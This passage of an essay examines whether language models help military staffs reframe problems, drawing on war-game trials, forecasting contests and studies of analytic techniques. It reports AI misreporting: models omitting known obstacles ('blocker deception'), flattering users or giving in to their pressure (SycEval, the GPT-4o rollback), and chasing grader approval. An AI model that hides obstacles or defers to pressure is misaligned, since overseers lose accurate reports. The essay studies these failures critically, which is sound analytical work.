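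Some of the time saved could not have gone into thinking at brigade headquarters. If a brigade used to take 35 hours to issue an order and now takes 23, its battalions get the other 12 hours for their own planning. The brigade's staff gains only the time within those 23 hours that it would otherwise have spent typing and formatting, and it now also has to check the drafts. At Fort Polk, staff officers caught wrong unit names, invented labels for map features, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes.

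Trainers could test the claim by logging how officers spent the 23 hours, or by keeping successive versions of the problem statement with the reason for each change. They could go further and give several brigades the same order, with evidence buried in its annexes that contradicts the main premise, and have half of the brigades plan with AI. They would then count how many staffs in each half noticed the contradiction, how many proposed another reading, and how many commanders adopted it.

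In a November 2025 trial, 32 students at the Army's staff college used a model to work out the results of each turn in a simulated Pacific campaign, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026). They completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two. The nine turns seem to be the combined total for two groups, so each group probably completed four or five.

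The students mostly used the speed to play more turns of plans they had already written. They also tried one limited branch, in which contamination hit a supply hub. The article reports that they found 40% more risks and branches than the other teams but does not explain the counting method. Even if the figure is right, they needed more than twice as many turns to reach it. The model did identify a fuel shortage at a staging base that the logistics planners had missed. Such a finding could save an operation, but it has no bearing on the operation's aims.

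Headquarters could also cut staff as AI saves them work. Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *The Machine Staff* that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely spare the part that coordinates it and answers for it. They want the Pentagon to try this in one headquarters first, partly because a small staff may struggle if it loses a section chief or its network. A smaller staff would also have fewer people who might notice the barges. If a headquarters cuts planners in proportion to the work saved, the remaining planners have no more time to question the problem than before.

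Richards and Arrington begin with a 2025 Air Force trial in which AI tools appeared to save a lot of time. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. But Richards and Arrington point out that the best tool's vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material before the software received the problem. "Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work with the available fuel and forces, so the test measured how well each side optimised a problem that others had already prepared.

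### Asking about what one doesn't know

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model most during mission analysis, when the frame is most open, and less in the later planning steps. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the 2024–25 academic year, when a small number of students had access to the tool in four of five planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate, connect this pattern with divergent thinking, in which people produce new ideas before sorting them.

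There are more ordinary explanations. Mission analysis involves a lot of reading, so students may have wanted summaries. The novelty may also have worn off, since many students became frustrated when they couldn't get useful results. Those who kept using the tool in the later steps reported better answers, but they may already have been the keenest or most skilled users. The evidence comes from surveys and the vendor's usage data, with no control group, and usage figures don't show whether a student wanted a new idea or a summary.

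Students also used the tool more outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer was much keener on it when an exercise cast him as a logistics or information planner. In the final exercise, when many students worked in their own fields, those who consulted the tool often found its answers redundant. Using it in unfamiliar fields could help a staff reframe, because an artillery officer who can quickly look up how armies move supplies may think to ask about canals. But someone new to a field has fewer expectations, so an odd answer is less likely to surprise them, as with a new recruit at Klein's kitchen fire.

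Students often asked one another instead of the AI. Chapa and Cantu treat this as an obstacle to adoption, and recommend set points at which a team must compare its work with the AI's. That may be useful, but when officers from different branches talk, one of them may well say that the problem seems badly framed. A compulsory comparison could raise a new doubt in that conversation or take up the time for it, and the usage data can't show which.

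An earlier Marine Corps trial did keep track of what students asked. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes how students at the School of Advanced Warfighting used a model called Hermes to plan how to deter an adversary without fighting. They asked about regional trade, elections and Chinese infrastructure as well as blockades and submarines. Their questions went beyond the usual military categories, but the subject of the exercise already called for that. Tadross worked for Scale AI, which built Hermes, and the article does not compare these students with others who planned without it.

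### Two disagreements with a model

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a practical exercise in which a group at the Army's staff college had to decide, as reports came in, which of a closed list of five enemy courses of action was most likely. The group had no intelligence officer, so it gave each report to Claude. After 40 reports, Claude assigned 60–65% to an envelopment at Lop Buri in Thailand, 30–35% to an attack elsewhere, and less than 5% to each of the remaining options. As in the border example, this left almost no probability for an explanation outside the list.

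Claude nevertheless suggested in the same assessment that the enemy might be preparing to attack along both lines and follow up whichever attack succeeded. Troop movements pointed to one line, while bridging equipment and rocket launchers pointed to the other. The group had instructed Claude to offer a better framework if it could find one, which may have helped.

The students thought the bridging equipment deserved more weight than Claude gave it, but they kept Claude's assessment as a contrary view to see which side later reports would support. The trial shows a model suggesting something beyond the list it was given. Noll and McConnell don't report whether anyone took up the idea of a double attack, or what the enemy in the exercise actually did, which would help show whether the idea was right.

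Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a turn in another war game at the college, in which three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model's result left the friendly force at 75% strength and the enemy at 40%, which the staff thought far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, they found that the model had factored in full support from aircraft and artillery, while they had assumed, without realising it, that this support would have little effect.

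They ran the turn again with weak air and artillery support, and friendly strength fell to 55%. The article concludes that this "proved" the original logic sound, but the test showed only that the model's results change sensibly with its inputs. Three real companies might do much worse than 75% even with full support. The discovery about the planners is still valuable, because Bryant's loop gives little help with assumptions a staff hasn't noticed. This staff noticed one because it asked about the reasoning before correcting the number.

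The same trial gives a reason to keep doubting such results, because the way officers described their plan affected how good it looked. When the staff described every friendly action in detail, the model's results consistently favoured the friendly side. A shorter prompt, covering only the main effort and key tasks, gave results that the staff considered more realistic.

### An anchor and an omission

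In a Pacific war game at the US Army War College, which teaches senior officers, a model's first answer made one team slower to change its mind (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026, *AI Command and Staff*). During the game, on 18 July 2025, the team asked an AI system called Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, yet one member still deferred to the system: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

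This looks like both automation bias and the Einstellung effect seen in the chess experiment. It is less clear that AI was the cause, because Wilcox and Metcalf report no comparison with a team that received the same flawed plan from a respected colleague. The players might have stuck to that plan just as firmly. The team did detect the problem within half an hour, but adopting a correction took longer.

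In an exercise on 1 July, officers training as Army strategists used a language model, Donovan, while writing a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students' papers overlooked Taiwan, which the scenario hadn't mentioned, and Donovan's output didn't draw their attention to it. The lead facilitator raised it only after they had finished. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such models cannot reason to new explanations, but one exercise isn't enough to establish that.

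The AI probably didn't cause the students to omit Taiwan, because the facilitator said students had been leaving it out ever since it faded from the news. But the AI didn't correct the omission either. The students rejected the AI's first recommendation, and their final proposal was far less aggressive, but they stayed within the same frame. The experiments with cadets and targeting personnel could not have detected this combination.

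Donovan ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) found that Donovan had guessed at movement times in an earlier game instead of calculating them, and that the contract didn't pay for improvements. Much stronger models have appeared since, so those failures are a poor guide to current systems. The deference may last longer, because people have more reason to trust a system that is usually right. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

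### Who set the frame, and who questioned it?

The table compares the trials in which officers used a model to plan or to analyse a situation. "Nobody reported" means that the published account doesn't mention anyone questioning the frame, though someone may have done so.

| Trial | Who set the frame | Who questioned it | What the organisers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army staff college, mission analysis | Authors of the scenario's orders | Nobody reported | Hours, and match with the human brief |
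| 101st Airborne brigade | The division, then the brigade's officers | Officers, using AI-written questions about the plan | Hours per order |
| Army staff college, Pacific war game | Students who wrote the plans | Nobody reported | Turns, and a count of risks |
| Marine Corps staff college | Designers of the exercises | Nobody reported | Usage and survey answers |
| Army staff college, five enemy plans | Designers of the exercise | Claude's assessment, by suggesting a double attack | The AI's probabilities |
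| Army staff college, air support | The planners, partly without realising | The planners, after a surprising AI result | Combat strength in each rerun |
| Army War College, Pacific game | The scenario, then Donovan's first plan | The players, after about thirty minutes | Observers' impressions |
| Army War College, cyber-attack | Designers of the exercise | The facilitator | Observers' impressions |

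In most rows, a person outside the team set the broad problem, as usually happens in a real headquarters. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes language models acting as a virtual higher headquarters in an exercise at the Army's staff college. In that role, a model instead of a person could supply the mission and the description of the situation that a staff then analyses, perhaps with another model's help.

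None of the organisers counted how often staffs questioned a frame with and without AI. The closest test, from Germany, concerned intelligence analysis rather than planning. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 29 soldiers to work with or without AI tools. Both groups had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using the same 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were directly useful, and another third had nothing to do with the attack. Seven experienced analysts with no time limit supplied the answers that counted as correct.

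The 14 soldiers with AI scored higher overall. They did better on questions with short factual answers but showed no clear benefit on questions that required an argument. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit on those questions.

Two of the questions had false premises. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, when none had. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. Yet the soldiers with AI outscored the others on every question except one, so they must have done better on at least one of these two. Some of them had evidently disregarded the tool's answer or never asked for it.

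## Can an AI system propose a better frame?

Current AI systems can suggest frames that their users had not considered, particularly when asked. They are less reliable at pointing out, unprompted, that a task rests on a mistake, or at maintaining that point when a user disagrees. Some military scholars make the much stronger claim that the way a machine reasons prevents it from proposing any new frame.

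### The sceptics' argument

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that a machine-learning system has no equivalent of orientation in Boyd's model. It finds patterns in data without the political and historical context that a commander uses to interpret events. It may therefore do well at logistics or image recognition but still fail when something unfamiliar happens.

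More data may not help. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so a system advising on one would have to learn from simulations, which depend on their designers' beliefs. There are more records of conventional wars, but an enemy who is losing has good reason to fight differently. Choosing goals is even harder. Johnson asks which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should sue for peace, and he denies that an optimised algorithm can encode the range of values people bring to such questions.

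This rests on the claim that machines reason by induction, while people can also reason by abduction. Induction goes from observed cases to a general pattern or a prediction about the next case. Abduction goes from a surprising fact to an explanation that would make it unsurprising. (Johnson glosses induction as "inference from general rules", which is closer to deduction, but his argument needs only the usual meaning.) An analyst who has seen three border build-ups end peacefully and expects the same of the fourth is using induction. An analyst who wonders why an exercise needs a stockpile of blood, and thinks of invasion, is using abduction. If machines can reason only by induction, they can never add invasion to the list.

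Wilcox and Metcalf apply the same argument to language models. Developers train these models on existing writing, which they argue inhibits novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War, so a model that relies on matching patterns would have none to use. They add that letting a model learn from its own simulations wouldn't solve this, because the simulations still depend on the available data. Their evidence is mainly the exercise in which both the students and the model overlooked Taiwan, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The 101st Airborne officers who planned with AI at Fort Polk reached a similar view from practice, and wrote for the Modern War Institute that no machine can adequately do the work of understanding the problem.

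### A counterexample nobody had found

The argument's weak step is inferring that a system trained on past data cannot produce anything new. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, every operator keeps the points of at least one line through the origin on that line. The problem is whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense: does every bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space of this kind map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space? Claude proved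 that the answer is no by building an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

No training data could have contained this counterexample, because nobody had found one. Wilcox and Metcalf could reply, probably correctly, that the model must have recombined known techniques, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples for other kinds of space by the 1980s. But they already accept that AI synthesises "pre-existing concepts into new patterns", which is close to what Boyd meant by creation, since his snowmobile contains no new parts. They add that only lived experience turns ideas into knowledge. That may be true of understanding an idea, but a system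 can propose one without that experience.

They also set a higher standard than most reframing requires. They describe abduction as reasoning about problems that have no precedent, but most of the explanations that organisations missed in the cases described earlier did have one. Warsaw Pact armies had held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia before invading it in 1968, five years before Israeli analysts explained away the build-up on the Suez Canal. A model trained on a lot of military history would have encountered that precedent. People can reason abductively, but they often don't. The head of Israeli military intelligence, for example, was using induction when he took a fourth build-up as "data of a drill".

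Games also provide evidence that models cope with the unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things and dropping any guess that fails, which is a modest kind of reframing. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, according to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On the 25 public games it needed 64% fewer actions than the human baseline.

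### Somebody had already asked the question

These results refute the claim that models can't produce anything new, but they don't show that a model would help a headquarters that is working on the wrong problem. For the invariant subspace problem, mathematicians had agreed on the question, the two possible answers and what would count as a proof. Claude may have changed its approach many times, but the question stayed the same. The border analyst's difficulty, by contrast, was that nobody had asked whether the list was complete.

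The games come closer, since the player has to discover the aim. But the designer still chose that aim, and the game responds to every move immediately. An enemy's supply system takes days or weeks to respond, and the enemy may be staging the response.

A model that is good at hard questions may still misunderstand an easy request. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, supported by other users' largely negative reactions, but it fits the distinction. A staff officer who says "rank these bridges" wants the enemy army to run short of supplies, and only someone who keeps that in mind has a reason to mention that the enemy could also move supplies by barge.

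A staff therefore needs three distinct abilities from a model: producing alternative frames when asked, noticing without prompting that a premise is false, and maintaining that point when the user disagrees. The evidence differs a good deal from one ability to the next.

### Offering alternatives on request

Models are good at proposing better frames. In the Army staff college exercise on five enemy courses of action, the group invited Claude to improve on their framework, and it suggested a sixth possibility. War on the Rocks has published lessons from military planning teams, the first of which is that a language model is most obviously valuable during divergent thinking.

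The best-known test of whether a model can supply a missing explanation comes from biology. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system that generates and ranks hypotheses. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how one family of mobile DNA comes to be in so many species of bacteria, a puzzle they had already solved but not published. The system's top-ranked answer matched theirs, which was that the DNA takes tails from many different viruses to get into new hosts. This is textbook abduction, but the task was made easier by a 2023 paper from the same laboratory, which had shown that the DNA takes viral tails and left only one more step. The researchers had also already recognised that the spread across species needed explaining.

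In the border case, the comparable request would be "What else could explain a forward surgical unit and a stockpile of blood?" Almost any current model would include an attack in its answer, but an analyst who is 91% sure of a bluff has little reason to ask.

### Noticing a false premise

Models do worse when the mistake is in the question. *BrokenMath* (Ivo Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) took theorems from that year's mathematics competitions, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. The best model, GPT-5, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Models have become much better at mathematics since then and would probably catch more of these. But catching them depends partly on whether a model considers that the person asking might be wrong, and skill at proving true theorems doesn't guarantee that.

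More recently, *Search Engines Never Say No* (Selvendran, 2026) tested whether AI search agents notice when a search has failed. Selvendran gave seven agents 557 questions and an index of 21 million passages, sometimes removing the passages that contained the answers. An ordinary search tool returns the closest passages even when none is relevant, so the agents got irrelevant text when the answers were missing. Two sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, declined to answer only 23% of the unanswerable questions on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 28%.

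Selvendran then replaced the tool's irrelevant text with one sentence refusing the search. With this change, the Qwen models declined to answer 97% of the time and Haiku 57%. A soft warning did not help, and an explanation worked better than a bare code. The rate for the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose by only two percentage points because they answered from memory. A standing instruction from the developer, however, raised their rate by 16 points.

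Answering from memory is often reasonable for general knowledge, where a large model may have learned the answer in training. It would be bad practice for "how many barges passed the lock on Tuesday?", which no model could have learned. The more general lesson is that the Qwen and Haiku models mostly failed to infer from a page of irrelevant text that something was missing, but many could act on that once the software stated it in a sentence. The German soldiers' AI search had a similar fault, because it found a passage to fit each of the two questions with false premises.

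A model may also notice an obstacle and not report it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". OpenAI's summary, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", so the problem seems to be in reporting obstacles rather than noticing them.

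Suppose the air staff asks a model to assess the enemy's supplies using the road reports and the canal photographs, but the folder of canal photographs is empty. If the model writes a fluent assessment from the road reports alone, without mentioning the empty folder, it removes the only sign that the canal evidence was missing. OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so a military developer could probably do the same, provided somebody knows about the problem first.

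There is some evidence on the other side. Theo Browne, an early tester quoted by 凤凰网, called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst launch ever but also described it as an excellent reviewer that finds problems other models miss. He was mostly reviewing code, though, and asking a model for a review already tells it to look for faults.

### Holding to the point

A model's doubt about the frame is of little use if the model drops it as soon as an officer disagrees. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to suit the user in 58% of cases. In 44% of all cases the change was from a wrong answer to a right one, and in only 15% from right to wrong. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to turn right answers into wrong ones. A confident officer who quotes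 doctrine might have the same effect.

Training can make this worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, which it partly blamed on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An army that retrains a planning tool on its officers' approvals could have the same problem, just as approvals of truck strikes kept the drones over the roads.

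Both examples are old for this field, and newer models may resist pressure better. Mowshowitz's impression is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is not reassuring, though pleasing a grader is different from giving in to an officer.

A useful test would separate a model's response to pressure from its response to evidence. Researchers could show the model the border reports until it raised the possibility of an invasion, then have a user object. Half of the users would cite their rank and insist that it was an exercise, while the rest would explain that the army was sending the blood to a civilian hospital before it expired. A good adviser would barely change its assessment in response to rank but would revise it substantially after hearing the explanation. A model that changed its assessment equally in both cases would be deferring to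 users whether or not they offered evidence. If it changed its assessment in neither case, staff would have another fixed orientation to work around.

### Why forecasting scores don't settle it

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026. In a separate comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. About a year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. These results might reasonably suggest that machines now understand world events about as well as the best people do.

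A forecasting tournament supplies the frame. Whoever writes the question "Will troops cross the border before 31 December?" has already thought of invasion and added it to S, the set of possible states, with a definition and a deadline. The forecaster only has to estimate P(s), the probability of each state. If the organisers had asked only whether the build-up was an exercise or a bluff, an excellent forecaster could have ranked first without adding invasion to the list.

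Such forecasters could still help staff choose which objections to investigate. Take the earlier example of 100 objections, ten of them sound, and suppose an AI forecaster flags eight of the sound ones and 18 of the others. The staff then has 26 to investigate, and nearly a third of them are sound, compared with a tenth before. People would still have to raise the objections, and the two sound ones that the forecaster missed would be harder to revive.

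Tournament organisers could also directly test the missing ability, which is choosing what to ask. They could give a model the news up to a certain date, ask it to write the 50 questions most worth asking about a region, and check a year later how many of the events that mattered its questions had covered.

### Several bad frames at US Forces Japan

The most interesting favourable account comes from US Forces Japan, a headquarters where no single frame worked. It has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner there, describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026) how he and his colleagues used language models in real campaign planning, mostly Claude Sonnet through Maven on classified networks.

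The planners had the models define the command's roles, missions and functions. The models produced one tidy, defensible framework after another, but each failed somewhere, usually because it subordinated one role to another. Since a new framework took almost no effort to generate, the planners could keep producing them, see where each failed and ask why. They concluded that the mission had no single logic. On their recommendation, the commander accepted three separate roles, each with its own missions and priorities.

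In this case the models' frames were all inadequate, but the planners learned from how they failed. People recognised the problem, then proposed and adopted a better frame. The models helped by making frames quicker to build. A staff that has spent three weeks on one framework will be reluctant to discard it, and may never build the second or third that would show the pattern in the failures.

Denzel also warns that a model asked for a plan will fit the situation to doctrine so smoothly that nobody sees where it didn't fit. The model tends to weight objectives evenly, so a commander can approve its plan without deciding what matters most. Denzel wants staffs to present several AI-written framings and explain where each one fails, so that the commander has to choose. In his view, commanders have to set priorities themselves because no analysis can find them in the data.

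The account is limited as evidence because it comes from one participant, with no comparison and no measure of whether the campaign plan was better as a result. It is also somewhat in tension with itself. Denzel says that campaigns succeed by favouring some objectives over others, yet the solution in Japan left the three roles unranked. He answers that this preserved clear priorities within each role, which may be true, but a sceptic could say the headquarters was avoiding a hard choice. Frames from one model may also share an omission. If a model leaves out canals 70% of the time, five independent attempts would all miss them only 17% of the time, but if it leaves them out for the same reason every time, generating more frameworks won't correct the omission.

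### What if the better frame looks mad?

A model might also propose a frame that is better than the staff's own but that nobody can assess. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) compares this with Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Grant went against the orthodoxy of the time and marched his army into enemy territory without secure supply lines. William Sherman, an excellent general, expected disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

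Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to make recommendations of this sort, and think commanders will find the more creative ones harder to understand. Their example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Asking for an explanation may not help, since a model can produce a reassuring one that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A commander would then have to follow a plan that looks wrong, or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who follows a similar one.

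Some of this is overstated. Claude's counterexample was extremely creative, yet it fits into five pages that other people could check. Finding an idea can be much harder than assessing it. The stories are also selective, because plenty of generals' plans that looked reckless turned out to be reckless. Sherman also knew Grant and had seen him fight, an advantage that a commander with a new system would lack.

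Hill and Blair borrow their remedy from the artillery, where two teams calculate the firing data separately and fire only if they agree. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, and people would investigate any disagreement before a recommendation went forward. This should catch many ordinary errors, though systems that learned from the same pictures of trucks could all give the same wrong answer.

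Comparing the answers of several systems works less well for the plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep. If each of three systems has an independent 10% chance of finding the brilliant plan, there is a 27% chance that at least one finds it but only a 0.1% chance that all three do. When the plan is found, the systems' answers will therefore almost always differ, and by Hill and Blair's own argument, the person reviewing them can't tell whether the plan is brilliant.

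How serious this is depends on which part of the frame is strange. A strange explanation usually implies facts that someone can check, so a commander who doubts that an army gets its food by barge can send an aircraft to look at the canal. A strange course of action is harder to check, because its success depends on how the enemy will react, and a war game only shows how the players think the enemy will react. A strange goal can't be checked against facts. If a model recommended letting food reach the enemy army because well-fed officers are readier to negotiate, analysts could look for evidence about the officers, but the commander, or more likely the government, would still have to decide whether they wanted a negotiated peace.

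## What helps people question a frame, and what does it cost?

Intelligence agencies and military headquarters had procedures for questioning their own thinking long before language models. Most of these procedures help people weigh explanations they have already listed, and few help them find a missing one. The better evidence supports sincere disagreement and discussion that brings out information only one person in the room has. Both take time, and a headquarters that hears too many challenges may stop listening to them.

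### Competing hypotheses

The best-known structured analytic technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the relevant evidence, then draws a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence. In each cell, the analyst rates how well the item fits the explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst drops items that fit every explanation equally well and adds up only the negative ratings, so the favoured explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on one or two items and lists future events that would confirm or overturn it.

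For the troops on the border, the matrix might look like this.

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical unit moves forward | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Stockpile of blood | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −4 | −2 | 0 |

An analyst who had only the first two columns would still choose a bluff, as with Bayes' rule. But the bluff would score −2, and ACH does not rescale that score. Evidence against every column is a reason to suspect that a column is missing. ACH's weakness is that its scoring rule still selects the least bad explanation, however poorly it fits the evidence.

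Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it, while the others worked however they liked. The task was to decide which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to, using 12 facts such as the languages he spoke. Analysts knew how common each trait was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a 46% probability and the next most likely 31%.

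| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few items | 15 of 25 (60%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

The group using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) took more of the steps that look careful but was no more accurate. ACH has no step for considering population shares, which probably explains why so few people in the group used them. Only five of the group's 25 members added up the negative ratings alone, as the method requires, so the experiment tests ACH as people use it after a short course.

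On a questionnaire afterwards, the ACH group's probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% on average, and the other group's to 154%. The ACH group's figures were also slightly less accurate, though chance could explain that. Rescaling each analyst's figures to add up to 100%, then averaging them across all 50 analysts, cut the error by 61%.

Real intelligence problems may be messier than the one in the experiment, but Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem should help with a messy one. A more important limitation for questioning a frame is that the researchers supplied all four tribes, so the experiment couldn't test the first step of ACH, which is to list the explanations. ACH gives little guidance on how to do that.

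### Written assumptions and imagined failures

In a key assumptions check, a team lists every assumption behind its current view, asks why each must be true, and works out what would make it false. The check is similar to the Critique step in Bryant's loop. Police hunting a sniper around Washington in 2002 looked for a white van, and many people assumed that the killer was a white man acting alone. The killers were a black man and a black teenager in a blue Chevrolet. Listing the white van as an assumption and asking what supported it might have helped, since the evidence was a few witnesses' reports. A team can't test an assumption that nobody thinks to list.

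In Klein's premortem, the leader tells the team that the plan has already failed, and each person spends a few minutes writing down why. They read out their reasons in turn, and the leader revises the plan. For the bridge campaign, the leader might ask the team to imagine that three months have passed, the bridges are down, and the enemy army is still well fed, and then to explain what happened. Someone who would hesitate to criticise the plan may find it easy to answer that the enemy moved its supplies by boat.

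A staff can also run a premortem on its goal by imagining that the plan worked and the war still went badly. If the plan was to starve an enemy army into surrender, they would ask why the army didn't give up. In Klein's usual version, people imagine that the plan itself failed, so this question doesn't come up.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people trust their plans too much, but it doesn't mean they have found the real flaw.

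### Does a devil's advocate have to mean it?

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group's view. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubts that this works, and describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants chatted by computer with three other people about how much compensation to award for an injury. The researchers had written the other people's messages in advance. Everyone favoured less than $150,000. Some participants then met a sincere dissenter who wanted far more, while others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

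People who had faced a sincere dissenter afterwards wrote down thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending their original view.

In the second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe the argument. After eight rounds on a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions than any of the three. The devil's advocate who believed the argument did no better than the other two, apparently because participants knew the role was assigned. The head of Israel's devil's advocate unit was in much the same position in September 2023, because he seems to have meant what he wrote but disagreeing was also his job.

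Nemeth's article gives no averages, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. The experiments also counted thoughts and solutions, which may not lead to a correct decision. But among 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey similarly found that groups whose members already disagreed were better at avoiding a one-sided search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate.

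Roberto (2012) reports a more favourable result for devil's advocacy, from an experiment in which groups tried to solve a murder mystery and each member held different clues. Groups with one member assigned to question assumptions did much better than groups without one. This is compatible with Nemeth's finding, because the experiment compared groups with and without a devil's advocate, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a sincere opponent. Solving the mystery also required people to share clues they already had, and almost any persistent questioner might help with that.

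A commander can't order people to disagree sincerely, but can find those who already do by asking staff for their views in private before a meeting, and then invite people from both sides. This fails when everybody believes the same thing, as most of Israeli military intelligence did in 2023, and the commander would then need somebody from outside.

Red teams, often made up of outsiders, play the enemy or attack a plan independently. In Millennium Challenge, a US war game in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played a Gulf adversary. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that US forces couldn't intercept them, and sank 16 US ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next. They had a practical reason, since thousands of people were waiting to test other things. Still, the red team had found a problem and demonstrated it vividly,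 but had no power to make anyone adopt the lesson.

### Recommending an answer or laying out the evidence

Most decision-support software recommends an answer and then explains it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative he calls evaluative AI. The person chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the tool presents evidence for and against each without picking one. An air staff could enter "supplies move by road" and "supplies move by water" and compare the evidence.

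Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a tool using a measure called weight of evidence. It compares how likely a piece of evidence e is if hypothesis h is true with how likely it is if h is false:

W(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the experiments, people using this tool made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who got recommendations, but they also ignored good AI evidence slightly more often.

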